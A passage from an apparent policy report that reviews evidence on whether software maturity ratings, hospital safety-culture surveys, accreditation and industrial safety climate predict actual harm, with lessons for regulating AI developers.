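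Hewlett-Packard's experience, which Harter and colleagues also mention, was less encouraging. The company set out to cut both its defects per line of code and its critical and serious defects tenfold in five years. After nine years, it had cut defects per line sixfold, but critical and serious defects only 2.5-fold. If it had started with 600 defects, 100 of them serious, it would have ended with 100 defects, 40 of them serious, and the serious share would have risen from 17% to 40%. (The real rise may have been smaller, because the 2.5-fold figure may be based on a count rather than a rate per line, and a growing company writes more code.) Hewlett-Packard's software still improved, but judging its progress by total defects would have greatly overstated how much safer it had become.

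A severe defect does not necessarily cause serious harm. The worst failures in an inventory system are crashes, lost data and wrong calculations, and a fault that is a nuisance in a warehouse could be fatal in a hospital. None of these studies counts security flaws separately. A flaw that lets an attacker in may never cause a crash, so ordinary users would have no reason to report it.

### Comparisons between companies

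The studies so far may cover fewer companies than they appear to. Three of the papers by Harter and colleagues describe the systems integration division of an unnamed IT company, and may well be about the same one. Studying a single company helps hold hiring and management fairly constant, but a regulator can't use it to judge whether a level 4 company writes safer software than another company at level 2.

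*Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods* (Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues, 1996) describes a survey of 138 people from 56 organisations in the United States and Canada that had undergone a CMM assessment. Almost a quarter of those at level 1 called their products fair or poor. Everyone at level 3 called theirs good or excellent, and nearly two-thirds chose excellent, compared with fewer than a tenth at levels 1 and 2. But these are the opinions of people who knew their organisation's level and may have worked hard to raise it. Some of the researchers also worked for the institute that created the CMM.

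A second survey in the same chapter, of 38 organisations, was less favourable. It measured maturity in four ways, including how far the organisations had standardised their processes and how well they managed projects. None of these measures had a significant relationship with the quality of the requirements documents, which set out what the software should do. With only 38 organisations, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect, but probably not a large one.

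Agrawal and Chari, in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* (2007), collected data on 37 projects from four companies, all at level 5. They counted the defects that customers found in the first three months of use. Only the size of the software predicted how many defects customers found. Complexity, changing requirements, staff skill and pressure to finish early had no significant effect. Agrawal and Chari take this as a sign that mature processes protect projects from such problems.

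They may be right, but a small sample would often give the same result, and only 31 of the projects had defect data. The study also included no companies from lower levels, so it can't show that level 5 companies have fewer defects. It does show how much level 5 companies differ from one another. Agrawal and Chari's model was wrong by about 49% on average when they used it to predict defects in projects they had not used to build it. So a regulator who knew that a developer was at level 5 and how big its project was could still make only a rough guess at the number of defects.

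El Emam and Briand (1997) reviewed the existing research and concluded that none of it established that better processes had caused the benefits. Companies might have improved anyway, hired better people or bought better tools. The published case studies were all success stories, and nobody knew how many failures had gone unpublished. Less mature companies were also less likely to count their defects.

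That last problem is hard to avoid. The consultant Capers Jones reported that companies at the top of his own seven-level scale had 90% fewer defects than those at the bottom. But when a client hadn't counted its defects, his firm estimated the number from similar clients that had. Leaving such companies out doesn't solve the problem either because, as El Emam and Briand point out, it narrows the range of maturity in the sample, which can make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

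### The argument over the CMM

James Bach, a software process specialist who had worked at Apple and Borland, made the best-known attack on the model in *The Immaturity of CMM* (1994). He argued that the model's success stories could equally be evidence for "people working together to achieve anything". A company that starts an improvement programme also gets its managers' attention, extra money and a common goal, and any of these might reduce defects. Showing that the CMM itself was responsible would require comparing it with a different programme.

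Bach also thought that the model undervalued talent. Microsoft, Apple and Borland were among the most successful software companies in the world, yet all three would probably have been at level 1 because they didn't manage their requirements formally enough for level 2. IBM reportedly scored well but still mishandled a huge air traffic control project. Bach feared "level envy", in which a company chases a higher rating instead of fixing its problems.

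Bill Curtis, one of the CMM's creators, replied in *A Mature View of the CMM*. He said that IBM officials blamed the air traffic control project's problems on skipping many of their own standard processes to meet an unrealistic deadline. If so, the company's rating reflected how it normally worked but did not predict how it would work under pressure, which makes the rating less useful to a regulator. On the successful level 1 companies, Curtis said that making money is different from making reliable products. Personal-computer software was notorious for its defects, and one large company made customers agree that they used its software at their "sole risk". This seems a good answer where safety is concerned, because a product can sell well and still hurt people.

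Curtis's reply was weaker on the evidence. He pointed to a growing number of case studies and said that the CMM's makers would have liked to run a controlled experiment but had found few volunteers for the control group. That is understandable, but it doesn't answer Bach's objection. The twenty-year study addresses the objection only partly, because it compares a company with its own past rather than with a company that tried something else. Still, Bach went too far when he republished his essay on his website, Satisfice, 25 years later and wrote that there was "not a shred of actual evidence" for the CMM.

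Curtis and Bach agreed on more than their tone suggests. Curtis also disliked the pursuit of levels, and warned that it turns an assessment into an audit with "canned" answers. The US Navy and Air Force were already using assessment scores to award contracts, but Curtis said that the institute trained its evaluators to compare bidders' particular strengths and weaknesses instead of scoring levels. Bach accepted in a 1999 postscript that the CMM was useful as a list of issues to think about. Bamberger (1997) used the CMM in her own work but ignored its levels and ratings.

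Some evidence supports looking at particular practices. In a third survey that Goldenson and colleagues describe, people whose projects had dealt well with risks, or had brought technical experts into the requirements work, reported less need for major rework. A regulator could ask a developer directly about practices like these, without assessing its maturity level.

Curtis also wrote that the CMM was meant for established organisations whose customers expect reliable products on time, not for "advanced research laboratories" or start-ups in garages. Frontier developers are hard to classify because they do advanced research and also sell products to millions of people. The CMM's record may be a better guide to their product work than to their research.

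### When nobody can say exactly what the software should do

Mature processes are good at making software match its requirements, but they help less if the requirements are wrong or vague. The twenty-year study rated each project's requirements from 1, where the developers were also the users, to 5, where the requirements were ambiguous, incomplete and changing rapidly. When requirements were clearer than average, the estimated share of development defects that were severe fell from 64% at maturity level 1 to 47% at maturity level 5. When requirements were more ambiguous than average, it fell only from 63% to 59%.

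A general-purpose AI model would probably belong near 5. Its developer may want it to tell a worried parent, but not a poisoner, which medicines are dangerous together, and both might type the same question. No specification covers every such case, and users keep finding new things to do with the model. A mature developer could test every release carefully against the same incomplete list of dangers and each time miss the ones that aren't on it.

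The study doesn't settle how much this matters. For production defects, maturity helped about as much when requirements were ambiguous as when they were clear. AI models are also extremely complex, and the study found that maturity helped more when software was more complex. But the study is a poor basis for estimating the net effect for AI, because it examined an inventory system whose programmers wrote every line, whereas AI developers train a model's behaviour into it and can't inspect it line by line.

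The software evidence applies most directly to the parts of an AI developer's work that are easy to specify, such as letting only authorised staff copy the model, testing the same version that will be released, and recording every report of harm. It gives much less reason to expect that a mature developer's model will behave well in situations that nobody foresaw.

Involving users looks promising for the harder part. Goldenson and colleagues also describe a study of requirements work in 39 projects, which found that involving users helped more when it was less certain what the software should do. When there was little uncertainty, involving them further made no difference. The benefit was in users' satisfaction and in how well the proposed system suited their organisation, not in defects. Still, the study suggests that appraisers should ask how an AI developer decides what its model ought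 to do and whom it consults, as well as whether it follows its own procedures.

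## Do safety-culture scores and accreditation predict harm to hospital patients?

Most of the software studies followed one company at a time. Hospitals are easier to compare because thousands of them do similar work, and official records show how many of their patients die or are readmitted within a month. Researchers have used these records to test staff surveys of safety culture. They have also tested accreditation, in which an independent body inspects a hospital against a set of standards. Hospitals with better survey scores tend to harm fewer patients, but the link is weak and inconsistent. Accredited hospitals do at best slightly better than others.

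### What the hospital survey asks

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality developed the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, which researchers have used in countries from Iran to the Netherlands. Its 42 items are grouped into 12 dimensions, such as teamwork and how managers respond to mistakes. *The impact of post-fall huddles on repeat fall rates* notes that nine of the dimensions concern the respondent's own unit and three concern the whole hospital. A hospital's score on each dimension is usually the percentage of positive answers. Agreeing that "patient safety is never sacrificed to get more work done" raises the score, while agreeing that only luck prevents more serious mistakes lowers it.

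In the survey, staff also grade their unit's safety and say how many incidents they reported in the past year. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* found that over 70% of respondents in Lebanon graded their unit "excellent" or "very good", and about 60% had reported no incidents. This may be because there was little to report or because staff kept quiet.

Despite its name, this is a survey of safety climate. Unlike surveys of workplace safety, it covers the safety of the people the organisation serves, as a survey of an AI developer would have to.

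### Scores and adverse events

An adverse event is harm caused by a patient's care rather than by the illness. Mardon and colleagues (2010) compared safety-culture survey scores from 179 US hospitals with a combined rate of eight adverse events, such as injuries during birth and objects left inside patients after surgery. They tested 15 measures of culture, adjusting for each hospital's size and ownership. Higher scores went with fewer adverse events on nearly all the measures, and seven of the relationships were statistically significant. For those seven, a hospital one standard deviation above average on culture had an adverse-event rate between 0.15 and 0.41 standard deviations below average.

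Suppose a regulator guesses that every hospital with a below-average culture score has an above-average rate of harm, and that every hospital with an above-average score has a below-average rate. If the coefficients are treated as ordinary correlations between two bell-shaped distributions, these guesses would be right roughly 55% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. This might help the regulator decide which hospitals to visit first, but it would be a poor basis for giving them different legal duties.

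The adverse events were from 2005 and almost all the surveys were from 2005 and 2006, so staff who had already seen patients harmed may have given their hospital lower scores as a result.

Vikan, Haugen and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of this kind, including Mardon's, in *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (2023). In 26 of them (76%), better scores were associated with fewer adverse events. The other eight found no such link. A newer systematic review, *Nurses' perception of patient safety culture* (2025), covers only Iranian hospitals.

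That count overstates the evidence for the surveys, because a study counted as positive if some dimensions of culture were associated with lower rates of some adverse events. One study of 44 US neonatal intensive-care units counted as positive although better scores were associated with only one of its nine outcomes, fewer infections. Another, in seven Chinese hospitals, compared 12 dimensions with seven adverse events, making 84 pairs. About four pairs would look significant by chance, and 12 were significant. A third study counted as positive even though units whose staff felt better supported by management had more reported falls.

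The table shows some of the larger studies in the review that took harm from patients' records.

| Sample | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 91 US hospitals, 18,223 staff | 12 complications | Fewer where overall scores were better |
| 30 US hospitals, 9,309 staff | 13 complications | No link with overall scores |
| 49 US hospitals, 871 staff | Surgical complications, deaths and readmissions | Fewer complications where scores were better; no link with deaths or readmissions |
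| 62 US emergency departments, 3,562 staff | Preventable adverse events | No link |
| 20 Norwegian hospitals, 8,800 staff | Deaths within 7 days | Fewer where safety climate was better |
| 171 US hospitals | Deaths within 30 days | No link |
| 600 US hospitals, 27,009 nurses | Deaths in hospital | Fewer where scores were better, but no link after allowing for nurses' working conditions |

The last study is the largest and perhaps the most informative. Adequate staffing and good working conditions may lead nurses both to rate safety highly and to keep more patients alive. If so, a hospital that wants fewer deaths should hire more nurses, which would also raise its culture score.

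Small studies have found much stronger correlations than Mardon and colleagues did. In seven Minnesota hospitals, the correlation between teamwork scores and infections after colon surgery was −0.96, which is close to perfect. But correlations from seven hospitals are very unstable, and researchers who find nothing in a sample that small may not publish. An earlier review, from 2013, pooled ten studies and found no significant link.

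The studies most relevant to a regulator are those that measured harm after the survey, and Vikan and colleagues found only five. Three of them counted harm from staff reports or a voluntary register, a problem explained below. The other two are more encouraging. One is the study of 91 hospitals in the table. The other covered 81 units in 42 US hospitals and found that better climate scores predicted fewer medication errors and urinary infections over the following months. The scores therefore probably have some predictive validity, but this conclusion rests on only two studies.

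In some studies in the review, nurses' and doctors' scores followed harm more closely than managers' scores did, which is another reason to doubt AI maturity surveys that only executives answer. Safety culture also varies most between units of the same hospital, so a single score for a whole AI company might hide a careless team among several careful ones.

Safety-culture scores are sometimes misleading. Farup (2015), in *Are measurements of patient safety culture and adverse events valid and reliable?*, compared two medical departments in Norway, using a survey of 185 staff and a review of 272 patient records. The department with the lower culture score had fewer adverse events. Two departments can't disprove a general pattern, but a regulator with only the survey would have inspected the department with fewer adverse events.

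### Accreditation

US hospitals have to pass inspections to receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They can have a state agency inspect them or pay a private organisation to accredit them, and about three-quarters choose accreditation. The largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, has over 80% of the market. Its inspectors look mainly at a hospital's resources and processes and less at whether patients do well, so accreditation resembles a maturity appraisal without the levels.

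*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. The study used Medicare records of more than 4.2 million admissions for 15 medical conditions and six types of surgery. It adjusted for patients' age, sex and other illnesses, and for hospitals' size, location and teaching status.

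| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 (−0.8 to −0.1) |
| Deaths, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Readmissions, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.4) |
| Readmissions, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.6) |

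Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher than the accredited ones, 3.4 stars against 3.2. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on deaths or readmissions than those with other accreditors.

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality, which seems a little too strong. Because they made four main comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.0125 instead of the usual 0.05, and the difference in medical deaths had a p-value of 0.03. But that difference was 0.4 percentage points, or one death for every 250 patients, which would matter a great deal if accreditation caused it. The study makes a small difference likely but doesn't show what explains it. It also compares two kinds of inspection, so it can't show what would happen if nobody inspected hospitals.

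In a column for the American College of Surgeons, *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019), Pellegrini defended accreditation by pointing out that the two groups of hospitals were radically different. None of the state-inspected hospitals was a major teaching hospital, and only four had 400 or more beds, compared with 403 of the Joint Commission's. Big teaching hospitals treat the sickest patients, and billing records don't show how sick a patient was. Small hospitals also rarely perform four of the six types of surgery in the study, so the surgical result depended largely on hip replacements.

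These are good objections. Adjusting for size can't do much when one group contains almost no large hospitals. But Pellegrini then multiplied the same differences by three million patients and credited the Joint Commission's hospitals with 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions. If the groups are too different to compare, that calculation is invalid too. Lam and colleagues also acknowledge a possible bias in the other direction, since richer hospitals may be more likely to pay for accreditation and may have better results because they are richer.

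Accredited hospitals look much better on processes. Researchers mostly from the Joint Commission, Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures*, studied how well hospitals scored on national measures of care for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The news site Health Imaging reported that 82% of accredited hospitals scored above 90% in 2008, against 48% of hospitals that had never had accreditation. It described these as patient outcomes, but they measure whether staff provided the recommended care. A gap of 34 percentage points on processes, next to a gap of 0.4 points in deaths, is a warning to anyone who plans to judge AI developers by their procedures. (The two studies cover different years and hospitals, so the contrast is only rough.)

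Other research is more favourable to accreditation. The Joint Commission's review, which Pellegrini cites, found positive results in 135 of 170 articles, but the Commission has an obvious interest in the answer. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patients' outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported none, and no study found that accreditation did harm overall.

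Some of the better evidence is from Denmark, where researchers compared 31 hospitals by how fully they met the same standards. Grading hospitals this way is closer to what a maturity-based rule would do. Fully accredited hospitals had lower death rates than partially accredited ones, though they may also have had better staff or more money. A Korean study, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, found that fewer heart attack and stroke patients died after their hospitals gained accreditation than before. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that treatment was improving anyway.

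Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, followed patients at 1,984 hospitals from three weeks before a surprise Joint Commission inspection to three weeks after it. Patients who arrived during the week of the inspection were less likely to die, and the death rate then returned to normal. A hospital can't hire many nurses or rewrite its procedures in a week, so staff probably took more care while inspectors were watching. If so, the inspectors saw better care than the hospital's patients usually receive.

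### Why reported incidents mislead

It would be much simpler to judge hospitals by the number of incidents they report. England has collected such reports nationally since 2003, and its hospital regulator has used the rates to assess individual hospitals. But the number of reports depends both on how much goes wrong and on how willing staff are to report it:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share that staff report

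Two imaginary hospitals are the same size. Managers at Hospital A blame whoever brings bad news, while managers at Hospital B thank people for reporting it and fix what they can.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions in a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Incidents that harm patients | 800 | 400 |
| Share that staff report | 5% | 15% |
| Reported incidents | 40 | 60 |

Hospital B has half the harm of Hospital A but three times the reporting rate, so it reports 50% more incidents (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). A regulator who relied on these reports would put extra duties on the safer hospital. Hospital A could also halve its reported incidents without reducing harm, by frightening its staff into reporting half as often.

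The percentages in the example are realistic. A review of case notes at one English hospital found that the national reporting system had captured only 5% of the incidents that harmed patients, and a 2012 US government report found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured 14% of adverse events among Medicare patients. Both figures appear in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015), which analyses the English data. English acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005 and more than a million a year by 2013, a rise plainly too large to be explained by hospitals becoming more dangerous.

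Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, had already found that hospitals with higher reporting rates had better safety-culture results in a national staff survey and better risk-management ratings. Reporting rates had no apparent link with death rates. Falls made up a smaller share of reports at hospitals that reported more, which suggests that their staff were reporting other problems that staff elsewhere left out.

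Howell and colleagues found much the same with several more years of data. In 2011 there was almost no correlation (−0.01) between a hospital's reporting rate and its adjusted death rate. Reporting was higher where staff said their hospital encouraged it (a correlation of 0.26) and lower where they said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). The reporting rate was not significantly related to whether staff had recently seen an incident. These correlations are modest, but they suggest that reporting rates reflect how a hospital treats its staff at least as much as how safe the hospital is.

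Howell and colleagues also write that hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims, but their tables show no statistically significant relationship between claims and the overall reporting rate.

A hospital can file many incident reports because it has a strong safety culture or because it hurts many people, and you can't tell which from the reports alone. England's patient safety agency came close to treating a high reporting rate as a good sign when it told hospitals that high and consistent reporting tends to go with a stronger safety culture (NPSA, 2009). That is reasonable as encouragement, but not as a way to judge a hospital's safety. Counts of AI incidents have a similar weakness.

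Reporting habits also distort the research on culture. If a better culture makes staff report more, studies that count reported incidents will understate its benefits or even make it look harmful. In Vikan and colleagues' review, 21% of studies asked nurses to estimate how often harm had occurred. These studies are likely to overstate the benefits, because a nurse who is happy at work may rate the culture highly and also remember fewer accidents.

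### Counting harm without relying on reports

Deaths are the hardest outcome to hide, and staff don't decide whether to record them. The Medicare study counted deaths within 30 days of admission, wherever they happened, so a hospital could not improve its figures by sending dying patients home. Readmissions and laboratory-confirmed infections also depend little on whether staff feel able to speak up. Researchers can instead read a sample of patients' records themselves or watch staff at work. *Association between patient safety culture, adverse events, and essential practices during childbirth* used observation in six Brazilian maternity hospitals and found fewer adverse outcomes where culture scores were higher, though six hospitals is a tiny sample.

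All of these methods measure harm imperfectly. Most hospital deaths are due to illness, so a hospital could make many dangerous mistakes without its death rate changing much. Records contain only what somebody wrote down, so a careful hospital with thorough notes may look worse than a sloppy one. Vikan and colleagues cite a review of operating rooms in which direct observation found more adverse events than surveys, incident reports or patients' charts. But observation is expensive, and people may behave better while someone is watching, as the study of surprise inspections suggests.

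### Does raising the score reduce harm?

Raising a safety-culture score may not reduce harm, even if the score predicts harm well. Only two of the 34 studies in Vikan and colleagues' review looked at culture and harm as part of an intervention. In one, from 2011, eight hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist, and researchers surveyed staff before and after. The hospitals where scores improved most tended to have the largest falls in complications and deaths, with a correlation of 0.71.

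That is the closest thing to evidence that a better culture protects patients, but the checklist could explain both changes. A team that checks for allergies before every operation will have fewer complications, and its members may then feel that their hospital takes safety seriously. With only eight hospitals, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to almost one. The other study, from 2021, covered two hospitals and 10,823 surgical patients and found no significant link between climate scores and deaths.

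A convincing test would randomly assign hospitals to a programme that aimed to improve culture without changing clinical procedures, then count harm from records. None of the 34 studies did this.

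## Do safety-culture assessments predict accidents in hazardous industries?

Medical mistakes usually harm one patient at a time. An accident at an oil platform, refinery or nuclear power station can kill many people at once, so it more closely resembles the worst harms that people fear from AI. Lesser injuries, such as falls from ladders and cut hands, are also common enough in these industries for researchers to count. Sites that staff rate well on safety tend to have fewer injuries, and fewer of the gas leaks and emergency shutdowns that can precede a disaster. But neither staff surveys nor low injury rates reliably predict where a disaster will happen.

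### Injuries to workers

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 90 studies. The correlation between each worker's opinion of safety and that worker's own accidents and injuries was only −0.14, from 27 samples and 27,639 people. A negative correlation means that better opinions go with fewer accidents. The correlation was stronger, at −0.39, between the average opinion in a team or organisation and the group's accident record, from 13 samples and 421 groups. One worker's accidents depend a lot on luck, which partly averages out over a group.

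A regulator would be rating organisations, so the group-level correlation is the relevant one. The observed correlation was −0.34, and −0.39 is an estimate of what it would be if the measures contained no random error.

Suppose a regulator surveys staff at 1,000 sites and inspects the 100 with the worst scores. If scores and injuries have a correlation of −0.34 and bell-shaped distributions, about 24 of those sites would be among the 100 with the most injuries, compared with 10 if the regulator had picked sites at random. The survey would therefore help the regulator decide where to send inspectors. But if the law gave the 100 worst-scoring sites extra duties, about 76 of them would not be among the 100 with the most injuries, and as many high-injury sites would escape those duties. The score is also a weak predictor for any single site, since it accounts for about 12% of the variation in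 injuries between sites and narrows the likely range for one site by only about 6%.

The link doesn't seem to arise only because the same people report both climate and accidents. For groups, the correlation was stronger with medical and official records (−0.42) than with accidents that staff reported in surveys (−0.21), although only two samples used survey reports. Timing is a bigger worry, because most of the 90 studies did not measure climate first and then track later injuries.

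### Which comes first?

Seeing a colleague injured probably lowers a worker's opinion of the company's safety. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, therefore separated studies by whether the survey or the injuries came first. In 11 samples of teams or organisations, researchers surveyed staff and then counted later injuries, and the correlation between safety climate and injuries was −0.24. In ten samples where the injuries came first, it was −0.29. The difference is small, but safety climate predicted later injuries no better than injuries predicted later safety climate.

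For a regulator who only wants a forecast, −0.24 is the better guide. Without the correction for random error, the figure is −0.22, and using that would reduce the number of dangerous sites found in the example from 24 to 18.

Even that may exaggerate what a survey adds. If injuries lower the score, and dangerous sites tend to stay dangerous, a low score may partly reflect past injuries, which the regulator could look up without a survey. A better test would compare sites that had the same number of past injuries but different scores. Reverse causation is another reason to doubt that pushing companies to raise their scores would prevent accidents.

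The correlation between safety climate and later injuries varies widely between settings. Beus and colleagues estimate that its true value could be anywhere from −0.65, which is strong, to 0.18, which would mean slightly more injuries where the climate was better. Nobody knows where AI developers would fall in that range. The correlation also weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods. Studies that surveyed staff before counting injuries followed them for about nine months on average, so they offer little support for a rating that lasts several years.

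Some questions predicted injuries better than others. Staff's view of how committed their managers were to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, and it was the only aspect of climate in this analysis whose link was fairly consistent across settings. Their view of the site's safety procedures had a correlation of +0.19, meaning that better-rated procedures went with more injuries. That figure comes from four samples and could easily be chance, and Christian and colleagues found −0.38 for safety systems in three samples. Still, a maturity appraisal concentrates on procedures, and these results are thin evidence that good procedures prevent injuries.

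Many surveys also asked staff how dangerous their jobs were. Beus and colleagues object that oil drilling is risky however well managers behave, and they found that such questions made the link between past injuries and safety climate look stronger. A regulator who used such a survey would partly be rating how hazardous the work is rather than how mature the organisation is. Engineers at a frontier developer might call their work dangerous because they take safety seriously.

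Most of this research counts minor injuries along with serious ones. Only two of the samples that surveyed staff before counting injuries were restricted to injuries serious enough for official US records, and the correlation between climate and injuries in those was just −0.08. Two small samples can't show whether climate predicts serious injuries. The official records are also incomplete. Beus and colleagues mention a US government audit which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported.

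### Certificates and codes of practice

A safety certificate is closer to a maturity rating than a survey is, because an outside auditor checks whether a company has defined its procedures, follows them and reviews the results. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel compared US workplaces with and without certification to OHSAS 18001, a widely used standard for managing health and safety at work that ISO 45001 has since replaced. The workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than others, and they improved further after certification.

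A regulator choosing where to inspect could use both differences, but a rule that pushed companies to get certified would benefit only from the later improvement. The companies in the study had volunteered, and certified companies might no longer start out safer if a certificate brought lighter legal duties. The study also counted harm to staff, so it can't show that a certified chemical plant is less likely to explode.

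After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the main US chemical trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme, which required members to follow codes on subjects such as pollution, emergencies and plant safety, but relied on their promises to do so. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and other chemical companies, and found that members improved more slowly. They argue that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

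Pollution and accidents are different outcomes, though. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at chemical plants. Their estimate depends on assumptions about why some companies joined and others didn't, but it and the pollution result could both be right. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant, whereas steady pollution mostly harms other people. If this explains the different results, a voluntary code for AI developers might work better against the theft of their models than against harms that fall mainly on the public.

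### Leaks and emergency shutdowns

Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, rather than everyday injuries. Such disasters are too rare for researchers to compare sites by counting them, so researchers count smaller failures that could lead to one.

*Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (Kongsvik et al., 2011) compared oil and gas leaks on 28 offshore installations with the results of a safety-climate survey of 2,188 people at one oil and gas company. Installations with worse climate scores had more leaks over the following 12 months. The scores also explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did, which is a reason to survey staff as well as examine equipment. But installations with more leaks in the 12 months before the survey also had worse scores, so the direction of cause is as uncertain here as it is for injuries.

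Aalberg, Kvalheim and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion in a much larger study, *Safety climate and work conditions related to acute spills and hydrocarbon leaks*. They used answers from 49,500 offshore workers in eight surveys between 2001 and 2015, and found "some support" for the idea that safety climate and working conditions predict leaks and spills.

The nuclear industry offers a better test because it keeps detailed records of many kinds of failure. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analysed a summer 2010 survey answered by 2,876 people at 63 US nuclear sites, nearly all of those in operation. They compared each site's average score with its record in 2010 and in 2011. The table gives some of the correlations, with asterisks marking the statistically significant ones.

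| Outcome | 2010 (year of the survey) | 2011 (next year) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns of a reactor | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Harmful events due to human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Closer NRC oversight because of poor performance | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Safety concerns that people at the site reported to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
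| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The study tested 11 outcomes in each of the two years. The overall culture score correlated significantly with the outcome in 13 of the 22 tests, when chance alone would produce about one. Some outcomes depend partly on the judgement of inspectors, who may have formed their own view of a site's culture, but shutdowns, impurities and lost production do not.

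These are still weak forecasts. The score accounted for about 14% of the variation in emergency shutdowns in 2010 and 7% in 2011. The survey was done halfway through 2010, so some of that year's shutdowns had already happened and may have influenced the answers. No reactor melted down, so the study can't show that the surveys would predict a meltdown.

Hospitals where staff reported more incidents tended to have a better safety culture, but nuclear sites where people took more concerns to the regulator, the NRC, had a worse one. Morrow and colleagues suggest that people who go to the NRC may have lost confidence in their own site's ability to fix problems. The same could be true of AI companies, where many internal incident reports might be a good sign and many complaints to the government a bad one.

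The nuclear survey also shows how hard it would be to base a legal duty on a score. Morrow and colleagues say there is no established threshold for a "healthy" culture. The average score was 5.61 out of 7, and a regulator who imposed extra duties on every site below 5.5 would have no evidence for choosing that number. Staff also rated themselves generously, averaging 6.54 on questions about their personal responsibility for safety, and those answers were among the least useful for predicting anything.

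Safety-culture surveys are also less reliable in small organisations. The study's figures imply that differences between sites accounted for only about 6% of the variation in individual answers, with the rest arising among colleagues at the same site. Averaging the answers of 46 people, the typical number per site, still gave a fairly stable score, with a reliability of about 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With ten people, the same calculation gives 0.37. A survey might therefore work at a large AI developer but be of little use to a regulator at a start-up with ten employees, where one unhappy engineer could change the result.

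### Texas City

At the nuclear sites, the culture score did not correlate with worker accidents in the year of the survey, though it did correlate with emergency shutdowns. BP learned through disaster that everyday injuries and process safety can be very different things.

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. In *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, the US Chemical Safety Board blamed failings at every level of the company. At the board's urging, BP set up and paid for an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Uchenna Izundu reports in the *Oil & Gas Journal* that the panel found BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety".

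BP's injury figures really had improved. But helmets, handrails and careful driving prevent many injuries without making an explosion less likely, because the risk of an explosion depends on things like alarms, pressure valves and maintenance. A company can get better at preventing injuries while neglecting explosion risks. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it took a drop in complaints about offensive answers as evidence that its models were also safe from theft.

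A culture assessment gave a warning before the explosion at the Texas City refinery. Telos, a consultancy, studied the refinery's safety culture in late 2004 and reported in January 2005 that workers had an unusual fear of a catastrophic accident. The explosion came two months later. This is the best argument for asking staff directly, since they knew something that the injury rate did not show. But it is only one case, and workers at other refineries may have been just as frightened without an explosion following.

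The Baker panel's findings have a similar limit. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the panel found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's US refineries. An assessment with the same results before the March 2005 explosion would have given BP good reason to improve all five, but BP could not have used it to predict which one would have the explosion.

### Snorre A

The survey on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, contained no such warning. In 2004 the oil company Statoil lost control of a well there, and gas escaped from the seabed beneath the platform. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, call it a near-disaster and trace it to a business culture that put safety-critical work under pressure to improve performance.

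Staff on the Snorre A platform answered a safety-culture survey the year before the blowout there. In *Assessing Safety Culture*, Antonsen compared their answers with two investigations of the blowout. The survey results were largely favourable, but the investigators described serious failings in how people planned the work, assessed its risks and followed the rules. A regulator relying on the survey would have had little reason to worry about the platform.

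Staff may have been too used to the platform's weaknesses to notice them, or conditions may have worsened after the survey. The survey may also have been partly right and the investigators too harsh. Investigators look for faults knowing that an accident has happened, and they would probably find some of the same faults on platforms that never had a blowout. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) warns that blaming a "poor culture" can end the search for causes too early.

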